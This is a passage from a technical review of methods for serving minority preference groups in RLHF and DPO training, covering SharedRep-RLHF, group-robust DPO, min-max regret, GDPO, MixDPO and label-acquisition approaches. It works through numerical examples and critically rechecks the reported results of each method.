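In the version of MaxMin-RLHF that Mukherjee and colleagues analyse, a frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a list of d features, φ(x, y), and each group has its own weight for every feature. SharedRep-RLHF puts a shared layer in between:

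r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B w_u

The matrix B condenses the d features into K traits, and w_u lists how much group u cares about each trait. Everyone's comparisons help train B, while a group's own comparisons are needed mainly to learn w_u. In the film-review test, d was 768 and K was 2, so the minority's data had to determine two weights instead of 768.

Mukherjee and colleagues give an upper bound on the error of these reward models that shrinks as the whole dataset grows and doesn't depend on the size of the group. This is too optimistic, because the model still needs data from each group to learn how much that group cares about each trait. If a group supplied only one comparison, its weights would be almost undetermined, however much data everyone else supplied. Sharing should reduce the amount of data a minority needs, but not to zero.

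The method should help most when groups have a lot in common. If a minority cares about something the majority ignores, the majority's comparisons provide little information about it, and the shared layer may leave it out.

### Results by minority share

Mukherjee and colleagues used different groups in the main film-review comparison than in their rerun. The majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted a mixture of positive sentiment (70% of its score) and brevity (30%). Brevity was therefore a shared preference, which suits SharedRep-RLHF. In a longer version of the paper, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) also report the majority's scores, so the last two columns can give the lower of the two groups' scores.

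| Minority share | Minority's score, max-min | Minority's score, SharedRep | Worst-off group's score, max-min | Worst-off group's score, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.687 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.567 | 0.670 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.706 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.725 |

SharedRep-RLHF scored higher for the minority than max-min training with separate reward models at every minority share. As that share shrank from 20% to 1%, the minority score fell by about 5% with SharedRep-RLHF, compared with 12% for the other method. A max-min model trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 for the minority, so SharedRep-RLHF still had room to improve.

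The worst-off group's scores show a larger advantage. Oddly, they also show that under ordinary max-min training, the majority was the worst-off group at every minority share. Lack of data can't explain this, because the majority supplied at least 80% of the comparisons. One possible cause is that each reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If the minority's model gave lower numbers than the majority's, training would have kept favouring the minority even when the majority was really worse off. Mukherjee and colleagues don't test this, but it would be easy to check by recording which group each update was for.

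They also report each model's win rate against the max-min model trained on the true rewards, a stronger opponent than Chakraborty and colleagues used. A win rate near 50% would mean that the group did almost as well when the rewards were learned from comparisons. On film reviews, the minority's win rates were 21–28% for ordinary max-min training and 25–32% for SharedRep-RLHF. These can't be compared with the 60% on P1, where the opponent was the untuned model.

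The second test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model. Both groups gave correctness 20% of the weight. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to elaborate, "Socratic" reasoning that works through guiding questions. The better result in each comparison is in bold.

| Minority share | Minority's score, max-min | Minority's score, SharedRep | Minority's win rate, max-min | Minority's win rate, SharedRep |
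|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | **0.310** | 19.9% | **29.7%** |
| 5% | 0.137 | **0.288** | 4.9% | **25.3%** |
| 10% | 0.194 | **0.293** | 11.4% | **28.9%** |
| 15% | **0.317** | 0.277 | **30.5%** | 24.9% |
| 20% | **0.296** | 0.270 | **31.7%** | 22.8% |

The paper's claim that SharedRep-RLHF dominates on the minority's win rate, with gains of 10 to 20 points, holds only for minorities of up to 10%. At 15% and 20%, the minority's win rate was higher with ordinary max-min training, by 6 and 9 points.

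The bias and variance discussed earlier could explain this reversal. With few comparisons, a separate reward model has high variance, and sharing reduces it. With more comparisons, variance matters less, and the restriction to 16 shared traits (K in this test) may become the bigger problem, since most of the data behind those traits came from people who wanted brief answers.

However, the numbers are too erratic to support a precise crossover point. Ordinary max-min training did better with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%, which shouldn't happen if scarce data were the only problem. SharedRep-RLHF's minority score was highest at 1% and lowest at 20%, although more minority data ought to help. The reported margins of error, only 0.002 to 0.004, are much smaller than these swings and probably don't include variation between training runs.

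The third test used Anthropic's HH dialogue data and TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters. The majority gave 70% of the weight to harmlessness and 30% to helpfulness, and the minority cared only about helpfulness. Two existing reward models supplied the scores. SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by amounts too small to mean much, from 33% to 34% with a 1% minority and from 30% to 32% with a 10% minority.

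Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the minority wasn't the worst-off group in this test either. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The majority had the lower score under both methods, so SharedRep-RLHF did worse by the max-min standard it was designed for.

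## What do group-robust versions of DPO change?

MaxMin-RLHF needs a reward model for every group and new responses from the language model throughout training. Ramesh and colleagues apply a similar worst-case idea directly to DPO, which needs neither. Their method, group-robust DPO (GR-DPO), trains on the usual preference pairs but gives more weight to groups that the model fits badly. GR-IPO does the same for IPO, a relative of DPO.

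Both methods measure how badly off a group is by its loss rather than its reward, so they protect the group whose choices the model predicts worst. That group may not be the one that likes the model's answers least.

### From an average to a game

Let L_g be the average DPO loss on group g's pairs, N_g the number of those pairs, and N the total. Ordinary DPO minimises

Σ (N_g / N) L_g

GR-DPO minimises the largest group loss instead:

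max over g of L_g

A maximum is awkward to train on, because the group with the highest loss can change abruptly between updates. Ramesh and colleagues rewrite it using a weight α_g for each group:

max over α of Σ α_g L_g, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

The two expressions are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest entry, and it reaches that entry when the worst group has all the weight. In the earlier example of an 80/20 split on one pair, ordinary DPO ended with losses of 0.223 for the majority and 1.609 for the minority. Weighting the groups equally gives an average of 0.916, and putting all the weight on the minority gives 1.609.

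Training then becomes a two-player game in which one player changes the model to lower the weighted loss and the other changes the group weights to raise it.

### One update, with numbers

Each training step works like this:

1. Draw a preference pair at random from the whole dataset.
2. Calculate the pair's loss and multiply it by N / N_g.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × that number), where η is a step size, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
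4. Update the model on the pair, multiplying the usual DPO gradient by α_g × N / N_g.

The factor N / N_g cancels out the effect of group size. A group with 20% of the pairs comes up 20% of the time, but the factor multiplies the weight of each of its pairs by five.

The effect is easier to see if we update both groups at once using their average losses. Suppose we start from the DPO-trained model in the 80/20 example, with equal weights and η = 0.5.

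| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| Old weight | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Old weight × e^(0.5 × loss) | 0.559 | 1.118 |
| New weight, after rescaling | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Push from each comparison | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Push × new weight | 0.067 | 0.533 |

Under ordinary DPO, the gradients from the two groups balanced at 0.16 each. Now the minority's gradient is eight times the majority's, so the margin shrinks. A second update with the same losses would raise the minority's weight to 0.8, because the weights depend on each group's accumulated loss.

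The margin will probably overshoot 0, since the weights still favour the minority when it gets there. The majority then has the higher loss and starts to regain weight. The game balances at a margin of 0, the compromise described earlier, which is also where the untuned model started. So when two groups want opposite things and the model has no information about who is asking, GR-DPO can do no better on that pair than leave the model as it was.

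Ramesh and colleagues prove that this procedure converges for restricted models, such as a language model in which only the final layer changes. The expected gap between the worst-group loss and the lowest achievable one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so halving the guaranteed gap takes about four times as many steps. The guarantee weakens as the smallest group's share shrinks, and it applies to the average of the model's parameters over training, not to the final model.

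### The prompt names the group

Ramesh and colleagues describe the group in every prompt, so the groups no longer have to share one margin. In principle, each group can get the answer it prefers.

The paper proves a related result for a developer who already has a reward function and looks for the model that maximises the reward of the worst-off group, minus the usual penalty. If every prompt names the group, the solution is the same as without the worst-case objective, because the best answer for one group doesn't depend on how much weight another group has.

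Ordinary DPO on the same prompts could also serve every group, given enough data, training time and model capacity. Group weights matter when these are limited, because the same parameters have to store every group's preferences. GR-DPO with group names in the prompt therefore mainly helps with preferences that the model has under-learned. MaxMin-RLHF addresses a harder problem, in which the prompt doesn't identify the group.

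### Weighting by loss or by size

A simpler way to protect small groups is to weight each pair by 1 / N_g, where N_g is the number of pairs in its group, so that every group has the same total influence. Ramesh and colleagues call this importance sampling and use it as a baseline. Importance sampling fixes the weights before training, while GR-DPO adjusts them during training.

Weighting groups inversely to their size and GR-DPO can move the weights in opposite directions. Suppose a large group with 80% of the pairs has a loss of 0.6 because its preferences are hard to learn, and a small group with 20% has a loss of 0.4. Inverse-size weighting cuts the large group's influence from 80% to 50%, even though its loss is higher. If GR-DPO starts from equal weights with η = 0.5 and the losses don't change, the large group's weight rises to 0.52 after one update and 0.73 after ten.

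Ramesh and colleagues tested both approaches on a synthetic problem with two groups, eight possible actions and 300 preference pairs. They made one group harder to learn by having it compare similar actions, whose rewards are usually close, while the other group compared very different ones. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

| Group sizes | Types of comparison | Worst-group result in the main set-up |
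|---|---|---|
| 20:80 | Same for both groups | Group-robust training slightly better than weighting by size |
| Equal | Harder for one group | Group-robust training better; weighting by size has no effect |
| 20:80 | Harder for one group | Group-robust training clearly better than both alternatives |

When the groups differed only in size, weighting by size did almost as well as the group-robust method. We would expect this if weighting by size corrects only for size.

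The appendix repeats the experiment with two other sets of features, and the results are less uniform. When both groups used the same features and had different types of comparison, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but a higher worst-group regret. It did better on the loss it optimises while choosing worse actions for the worst-off group, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. GR-DPO did not have this problem and had the lowest worst-group regret of all the methods in those tests.

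### The test on Gemma-2B

The language-model test uses GR-IPO, not GR-DPO. IPO addresses a weakness of DPO on datasets that contain one label per pair. Such data seems to show that everyone prefers the chosen response, so DPO can keep widening the margin without limit. IPO instead aims for a fixed gap. Let h be the DPO margin divided by β. The loss is then

(h − 1 / (2β))²

Ramesh and colleagues set β to 0.01, which makes the target 50 and the loss of an untuned model 2,500. Their group losses are therefore in the thousands, while DPO losses are usually below 1.

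The experiment ran the five-country survey test described earlier on Gemma-2B, a small open model. Each prompt asked for the opinion of people in a named country and listed the options, and the response was a single letter. Supervised fine-tuning first trained the model to give each country's most popular answer. The experiment then compared IPO with GR-IPO over five random seeds.

GR-IPO had lower worst-group loss, higher worst-group accuracy and more even losses across countries. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the values. Judging by the axes, worst-group accuracy was around 0.70 to 0.75, so the gain was probably a few percentage points. The worst-group losses were roughly 1,600 to 2,000. If h were the same for every pair, a loss of 2,000 would mean h = 5.3 and a loss of 1,600 would mean h = 10, so both methods were still far from the target of 50.

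The table assumes, as before, that the two worst-performing groups were Egypt and Japan.

| | Nigeria | Egypt | India | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey items | 572 | 570 | 376 | 309 | 712 |
| Influence under ordinary IPO | 22.5% | 22.4% | 14.8% | 12.2% | 28.0% |
| Influence if weighted by size | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Change in weight under GR-IPO | Down | Up | Down | Down | Up |
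| Items held out for testing | 57 | 57 | 38 | 31 | 71 |

GR-IPO shifted influence from China to Japan, one of the worst-off groups, whereas weighting by size would have shifted it from Japan to China. The paper doesn't include weighting by size in this test, so it can't show how much worse the results would have been.

Ramesh and colleagues attribute the two groups' low scores to the base model because supervised fine-tuning had converged without differences between groups. But the countries also answered different numbers of questions, and some countries' questions may have been harder.

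The size of the improvement is uncertain because each country had only 31 to 71 test items. If each item gave one test pair, an accuracy of 0.72 on 57 pairs has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Running five seeds doesn't remove this uncertainty if they share the same test items. The group weights also may not explain the whole improvement, because the training settings differed. Ramesh and colleagues tuned each method separately, which is reasonable, but GR-IPO used twice the learning rate of IPO, and its schedule depended on the worst group's validation loss instead of the average.

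The test also provides little evidence about opposed preferences, because every prompt named the country, which let the model give Egyptians and Japanese people different answers.

### When a high loss doesn't mean neglect

GR-DPO assumes that the group with the highest loss needs the most help. That assumption can fail when members of a group disagree with each other.

Suppose one group splits 60/40 on every pair and another splits 95/5. Even a model that has learned both groups' preferences perfectly has a loss of 0.673 for the first group and 0.199 for the second. If training starts from equal weights with η = 0.5 and the losses stay at those levels, the first group will have more than 99% of the weight within 20 updates, although further training can't lower its loss. The second group's loss could rise to 0.673, barely better than an untuned model's 0.693, without raising the maximum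 of the two losses.

Neither of the paper's tests could reveal this problem, because both used preferences that were more consistent than those of real annotators. In the synthetic data, the action with the higher reward always won, and in the survey data, the most popular answer always won.

Careless annotators create a similar difficulty because a model also predicts their choices badly. *RE-PO* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach to GR-DPO, estimating each annotator's reliability and giving less weight to unreliable ones. In a test on MultiPref, using labels from 227 real annotators, RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, an automated test of answer quality, to 44.4%, from 39.3% under ordinary DPO.

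The method rated most annotators as reliable and gave the rest less weight. Some of the rest may have been careless, but others may have had unusual tastes. AlpacaEval can't be used to tell these cases apart because it doesn't measure whether the model still serves the annotators who were given less weight. Reliability weighting risks removing minority views, but group-robust training could amplify the mistakes of careless annotators.

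### Comparing each group with its own best

Chidambaram and colleagues deal with the first of these problems by using min-max regret, which minimises the largest regret among the groups. A group's regret is the gap between its reward and the highest reward it could get, so a group near its highest possible reward has low regret even if its reward is low.

This can lead to a different choice from maximising the lowest reward. Suppose a developer has to choose between models p and q:

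| | Group A's reward | Group B's reward | Lowest reward | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable for each group | 10 | 2 | | |
| Model p | 3 | 2 | **2** | 7 |
| Model q | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1** |

Max-min reward selects p because the worst-off group gets 2 under p but 1.5 under q. Min-max regret selects q because group A would get 7 units less under p, while group B would get only half a unit more.

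The argument for p is that group B has the least, so even a small gain for it should take priority. But the choice of p depends on the arbitrary zero points discussed earlier. If we add 5 to all of B's rewards, the lowest reward becomes 3 under p and 6.5 under q, so max-min reward also selects q.

Regret avoids this problem but still depends on the units of reward. If we divide all of A's rewards by 20, the highest regret becomes 0.35 under p and 0.5 under q, and min-max regret switches to p. Min-max regret can therefore neglect groups whose members choose inconsistently, because their regrets are small. GR-DPO has the opposite bias, since inconsistent choices raise a group's loss.

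### How min-max regret training works

Chidambaram and colleagues start with the group models and membership probabilities from EM-DPO, the clustering method described earlier. A second stage, min-max regret aggregation, uses these to train a single shared model:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Give each annotator the average of the group weights, weighted by their probability of belonging to each group.
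3. Train the shared model for a few batches with DPO, using these annotator weights.
4. Calculate each group's regret under the shared model.
5. Set each group's new weight in proportion to e^(η × regret), and repeat from step 2.

Suppose group 1 has a weight of 0.2 and group 2 has 0.8. An annotator who is 90% likely to belong to group 1 gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. One who is 90% likely to belong to group 2 gets 0.74.

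This method resembles GR-DPO with regret in place of loss, but it is meant for cases where nobody knows the user's group when the model is in use. It only approximates minimising regret, because doing so directly would require the shared model to write new responses throughout training and every group's model to score them, which takes much more computing power and memory.

The paper also describes an alternative that takes less compute because it trains no new model and only chooses how often to use each group's existing one. Suppose group 1 loses 2 units whenever it gets group 2's model, and group 2 loses 4 units whenever it gets group 1's. Using each model half the time gives group 1 an average loss, or regret, of 1 and group 2 a regret of 2. Using group 1's model a third of the time and group 2's the rest gives both groups a regret of 1.33. No other mix of the two models has a lower maximum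 regret.

### Regret results

Chidambaram and colleagues compared their trained shared model with ordinary DPO and with choosing uniformly among the group models. They used the four-country survey answers and the personality data described earlier. The groups here are the four that EM-DPO inferred for each dataset.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Survey answers** | | | | | |
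| Min-max regret | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 | **1.73** |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 | 3.18 |
| Uniform choice | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 | 3.54 |
| **Personality data** | | | | | |
| Min-max regret | 0 | 3.44 | 0 | 1.74 | **3.44** |
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 4.14 | 0 | 1.46 | 4.14 |
| Uniform choice | 5.98 | 6.26 | 4.44 | 4.80 | 6.26 |

Compared with ordinary DPO, the highest regret fell by 46% on the survey answers but only 17% on the personality data. The paper's claim that its method almost halved regret on the personality data is true only in comparison with uniform choice. Group 4's regret on that dataset rose from 1.46 to 1.74, which the min-max objective allows because group 4 still had much less regret than group 2.

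Mexico appears to have the highest regret on the survey answers, but it supplied twice as much data as Britain, so here too the worst-off group wasn't the smallest.

The Bradley-Terry model can roughly convert these numbers into how often a group would choose its own model's answers over the shared model's. If the group's own model produced answers worth 3.18 more on every prompt, members would choose them 96% of the time. If the difference were 1.73, they would choose them 85% of the time. On the personality data, the improvement is only from 98% to 97%, so the worst-off group would still almost always prefer its own model's answers.

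On the personality data, group 2 had a regret of 3.44, while groups 1 and 3 had none. When groups want different things, an ideal min-max solution would normally allow a little regret in the groups with none to reduce it in the group with the most. The approximate algorithm may not have reached that solution. The zeros are also hard to interpret because the method counts negative regret as zero.

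A larger concern is that the shared model is trained to reduce regret under the same EM-DPO rewards later used to score it, while ordinary DPO is not. If those rewards misrepresent a group's preferences, the shared model could have low regret while giving actual members of that group worse answers. This is a serious possibility on the personality data, where EM-DPO's accuracy was only 58% for the two opposed personalities. The shared model's accuracy on the original countries and personalities would be a more independent check, but the paper's main results give accuracy only for the separate models and ordinary DPO.

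### Later comparisons with DPO

Later comparisons of group-robust training with DPO in other settings have had less encouraging results. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) built a method that protects against several kinds of change between training and use. One version has only the group-level protection, which limits how far the group weights can move from the groups' training shares. GR-DPO is the special case without that limit.

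The experiments tested two small models on text from a dataset about emotions, and reward functions labeled the preferences instead of people. The groups were six clusters of similar prompts and responses. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Test data | Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO | Qwen2.5-0.5B, group-robust | Llama-3.2-1B, DPO | Llama-3.2-1B, group-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 77.78 | 77.27 | 86.19 | 87.02 |
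| Different mix of groups | 76.15 | 76.76 | 83.44 | 83.39 |
| Reworded prompts | 76.98 | 78.28 | 85.43 | 85.86 |
| Changed preferences | 78.16 | 79.24 | 81.42 | 81.22 |
| All three changes | 76.40 | 76.11 | 82.61 | 82.90 |

Group-robust training did better than DPO in six of the ten comparisons and worse in four. The average gain was about 0.3 percentage points, and the largest was 1.3. DPO had left room for larger gains. In the first row, Qwen's worst group was 9 points below the model's average accuracy under DPO, yet group-robust training slightly lowered that group's accuracy. A version of the method that trained on slightly altered prompts, without the group-level protection, raised the group's accuracy to 83.77%.

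In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared group-robust DPO with other methods for answering questions about European financial regulation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 359 pairs labelled by AI judges. Group-robust DPO scored 2.056 out of 5 and ordinary DPO 2.085, and both had a 49% win rate against the untuned model. The study doesn't report a worst-group score, so it shows only that the two methods had similar overall quality on this task.

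*RLHF* (2025), a survey of alignment methods, says that GR-DPO narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served demographic groups by 34% on a benchmark called Open-Opinions, with no loss in average win rate. Neither the figure nor the benchmark appears in the GR-DPO paper by Ramesh and colleagues, so the figure shouldn't count as evidence for their method.

None of these group-robust tests used groups of real annotators who had compared chatbot answers. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) does use PRISM's real raters and their demographics, to test whether training on the preferences of demographically representative panels, chosen by lottery, changes a model's behaviour compared with training on the full pool. This addresses who should have influence over the model, but it doesn't give extra weight to the group the model serves worst.

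## Can minority preferences be kept without a worst-group objective?

Max-min and group-robust training concentrate on whichever group is doing worst. Other methods try to preserve minority preferences without this focus. They match the spread of opinion within a group, let the strength of preferences vary, collect more labels from people whose choices are hard to predict, or adapt the model to the user. Several beat DPO on the measures their developers chose, but those measures are often weak evidence of whether a minority is satisfied.

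### Matching the distribution of views

Yao and colleagues designed group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO) to express each opinion as often as the group holds it. The model answers in two steps. It picks a stance b on the prompt x, then writes a response y that expresses that stance:

P(y | x) = Σ P(b | x) · P(y | b, x)

Each step has its own training loss. One penalises differences between the model's stance probabilities and the group's actual opinion shares. The other is the usual DPO loss, but with the chosen response's stance added to the prompt.

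Suppose 80% of a group approves of a policy and 20% disapproves. A model trained with ordinary DPO sees contradictory preference pairs and, at a low β, learns to approve almost every time. Under GDPO the pairs no longer conflict, because one teaches the model how to express approval and the other how to express disapproval. The model learns the 80/20 split separately, as a probability. In the GR-DPO tests the prompt named the user's group, whereas a GDPO model chooses the stance itself.

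Yao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn survey questions into short dialogues and trained separate models for three countries. They measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between each model's stance probabilities and the country's survey answers, which is 0 when the two are identical.

| | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, supervised fine-tuning | 0.261 | 0.263 | 0.295 |
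| GPT-2 Large, DPO | 0.385 | 0.370 | 0.482 |
| GPT-2 Large, GDPO | **0.188** | **0.187** | **0.185** |
| Pythia-2.8B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| Pythia-2.8B, DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| Pythia-2.8B, GDPO | **0.068** | **0.083** | **0.087** |

Both methods started from a fine-tuned model. In all six cases, DPO moved it away from the country's views and GDPO moved it closer.

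This is partly by design, since GDPO trains directly on the opinion shares and DPO doesn't. When Yao and colleagues tried each loss alone, only the stance loss greatly reduced the distance. So the improvement seems to come from giving the model the survey results, not from a better way of learning from preference pairs.

GDPO also raised the margins on minority pairs, which had fallen under DPO, but the two margins probably measure different things. A DPO margin measures whether tuning moved the model towards the minority's view. GDPO's margin is presumably computed with the stance in the prompt, as its loss is, so it measures whether a model given the minority's view can identify a response that expresses it.

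A bigger weakness is that the models' responses often didn't express the stance they had just chosen. GPT-4o judged that GDPO's responses expressed the chosen stance only 47–63% of the time, compared with 36–47% for DPO. A model could therefore choose a minority stance at the right rate and still often fail to express it. These were small, old models, and current ones would probably do much better.

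On real Amazon film reviews, with star ratings as the stances, GDPO again came closest to the true distribution, and its reviews matched their ratings best.

Another team found smaller benefits from GDPO on other measures. *A-IPO* (Wang, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compared GDPO with DPO on three datasets, using the same two base models. GDPO's win rate was higher in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 7.0 percentage points, but by only 0.5 and 1.1 points on the dataset built from the same global surveys. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because win rate doesn't measure how well a model matches a distribution of opinions.

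### Proportional answers and the worst-off group

Expressing views in proportion is a different goal from serving the worst-off group. Suppose again that 80% of people want answer A and 20% want answer B. The table shows how often each group gets the answer it wants:

| | Majority | Minority | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Answer in proportion | 80% | 20% | 68% |
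| Maximise the lower figure | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Proportional answers sometimes give the minority what it prefers, but it remains much worse off than the majority. Smaller minorities also get less protection. A 1% minority would get its preferred answer 1% of the time, while a max-min model would give it that answer half the time.

Proportional sampling also does not search for an answer that suits everyone. In the film-review test, a model using it might write long, enthusiastic reviews for most requests and short, lukewarm ones for the rest, instead of the short, positive reviews that max-min training produced.

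Proportional sampling makes sense for simulating a survey or showing a large audience the range of opinion. It is less useful to someone who asks one question and gets a randomly chosen view.

GDPO also needs a separate model for each group and data labeled with the stance behind each response. Yao and colleagues suggest that a language model could infer missing stances. They had GPT-4o do this for 300 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset, and GPT-4 condensed the results into 23 statements, including one about not promoting illegal or harmful activities.

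### Letting preference strength vary

MixDPO, proposed by Imai and colleagues, lets β vary between comparisons. In DPO's model of choice, a higher β means that people choose the response with the higher reward more consistently. Imai and colleagues argue that DPO's fixed β lets common but weak preferences outweigh rare but strong ones.

Let h be the DPO margin divided by β, as before. DPO's loss on a pair is −ln σ(βh). MixDPO replaces σ(βh) with its average over a distribution of β values:

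loss = −ln (average of σ(βh) over β)

Training fits this distribution along with the language model, and it doesn't need group labels. One version uses a log-normal distribution and adds only about 2% to training time, while the other uses a Gamma distribution and adds about 10%.

However, every comparison gets the same distribution of β, so the method can't tell which annotators feel strongly. What it does change is how hard each pair pushes on the model. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, instead of always 0.1:

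| Current value of h | Push under DPO | Push under MixDPO |
|---|---|---|
| −20 (badly wrong) | 0.088 | 0.052 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| +20 (clearly right) | 0.012 | 0.010 |

The reduction is largest for pairs that the model gets badly wrong. This helps if those pairs are mislabeled, but it weakens the influence of a minority whose real preferences the model has backwards.

In the 80/20 example, DPO with β = 0.1 settles at h = 13.86. MixDPO with these two β values settles at about 15.7, so the model's odds in favour of the majority's answer are about six times as high. The Gamma distribution that Imai and colleagues start from would give about 14.5. Learning the distribution could change these figures, but varying β doesn't by itself stop a majority from outvoting a minority. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their method models differences in how strongly people respond to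 a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

They report these win rates, in percent, against the fine-tuned models from which training began:

| | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | **62.3** |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | **67.9** |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | **47.6** |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | **70.8** | 67.5 |
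| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | **71.7** | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | **73.8** | 54.9 |

The log-normal version matched or beat DPO every time. The Gamma version had the largest gains but lost to DPO by 11 and 17 points on HH.

The gains on PRISM may be smaller than they look. The paper's appendix has a second set of results, in which DPO on Pythia-2.8B scores 58.7% instead of 51.1%. The log-normal and Gamma versions score 61.0% and 64.0%, so their gains over DPO fall from 8.5 and 11.2 points to 2.3 and 5.3. A log-normal version that doesn't learn its distribution scores 63.5%, so learning the distribution may not have caused the gains.

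The evidence about subgroups comes from margins on PRISM with Pythia-2.8B. Both versions of MixDPO had average margins equal to or higher than DPO's for subgroups defined by age, gender, education, employment and type of conversation. Their micro and macro averages were also higher.

The difference in scale mentioned earlier could explain part of this. In the 80/20 example, both methods learn that 80% of people prefer A, but MixDPO requires a 13% larger raw difference to represent it. If the average β also fell during training, the raw differences would grow further. Stretching the scale would tend to raise margins for many subgroups, as happened here, without the model ranking more of their pairs correctly. Reporting reward accuracy for each subgroup would test this, because accuracy depends only on the sign of h, which stretching doesn't change. The higher win rates suggest that MixDPO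 did more than stretch the scale, but they don't show which groups benefited.

### Collecting labels where predictions are poor

Better data might help a minority more than a different loss function would. *Who Should We Listen to More?* studies the case of a developer who has AI-generated guesses about everyone's choices and can afford to replace some of them with real labels. Its method, welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), selects which labels to buy.

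For each comparison, a base model predicts the probability p that a particular person will choose the first response. Three other models make the same prediction, and their average is μ. The expected squared error of the base model's guess is then

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

WAPA buys the label with the largest estimated benefit, updates that person's score and repeats. The benefit is roughly

s × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

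where w is a priority set by the developer and U measures how well the data currently represents the person, from 0 to 1. When ρ is 1, U has no effect. Lower values of ρ favour people whom the data represents badly, and the paper proves that a sufficiently low value leads to the max-min choice of labels. The main experiments go only as far as ρ = −5. At that setting, a person with U = 0.77 gets 26% more weight than one with U = 0.82. These are about the scores of the worst-represented tenth and the average person in one of the datasets.

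In tests on simulated people with written profiles, the researchers obtained 20% of the real labels and used AI-generated labels for the rest. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on this mixture with DPO and compared it with models trained on only AI-generated labels and only real ones. With ρ at −5 and double priority for a randomly chosen tenth of people, WAPA closed 75–86% of the gap between those two models in average prediction quality. BAL-PM, an existing method for choosing labels, closed 50–59%.

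On a 100-point scale, WAPA scored 0.7 to 1.3 points higher than BAL-PM for the worst-predicted tenth of people and 0.3 to 0.5 points higher on average. The method therefore helped the worst-off people more than the average person, but both gains were small.

Those gains came mostly from finding informative comparisons, not from prioritizing badly represented people. On two datasets, the researchers trained models under four combinations of w and ρ. For people whose labels were in the training data, scores differed by at most 0.13 points across the four settings. WAPA beat buying random labels by at least 0.37 points.

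The formula for s also has a weakness similar to GR-DPO's. Suppose one person chooses at random, another picks the first response 95% of the time, and all the models predict both people's probabilities exactly. The value of s is 0.25 for the first person and 0.0475 for the second. WAPA would rate the first person's label as about five times as valuable, although it would reveal almost nothing about that person's tastes.

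Thirteen people also ranked some of the models' responses by how well they suited the simulated people. WAPA's average rank was 2.30, where 1 is best, compared with 2.31 for training on all the real labels and 2.75 for random labels. However, the raters were judging what a described person would want rather than giving their own preferences.

### Separate and steerable models

If a developer knows who the user is, groups no longer have to share one set of preferences. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained a separate reward model for each of seven countries in PRISM. They started from a general-purpose reward model and used it to select each country's training pairs:

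1. Filter out the pairs on which the general model clearly agrees with the country's annotators.
2. Give less weight to the pairs on which it strongly disagrees with them. If it scores the rejected response 1.4 points higher than the chosen one, for example, the pair's weight falls from 1 to 0.25.

The second step is meant to limit the influence of errors and extreme views. But it also discounts the preferences that differ most from the mainstream. The effect is visible in the average accuracies for the smaller of the two base models:

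| Training | All pairs | Pairs where the country disagrees with the general model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Weighting alone made the model worse at representing the country's distinctive preferences. Filtering alone made it worse than a coin flip overall.

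Oh and colleagues favour the tuned version for its overall accuracy and treat a very high score in the last column as a sign of bias. The untuned combination looks better for keeping minority preferences. Its accuracy on the contested pairs was 13 percentage points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss in overall accuracy. This advantage may not carry over to other models. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the untuned combination had lower overall accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning (61.4% against 62.9%).

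The method needs to know the user's country, and a country's model can still neglect minorities within that country. Oh and colleagues tested only reward models, so their results don't show what a language model trained with those reward models would write.

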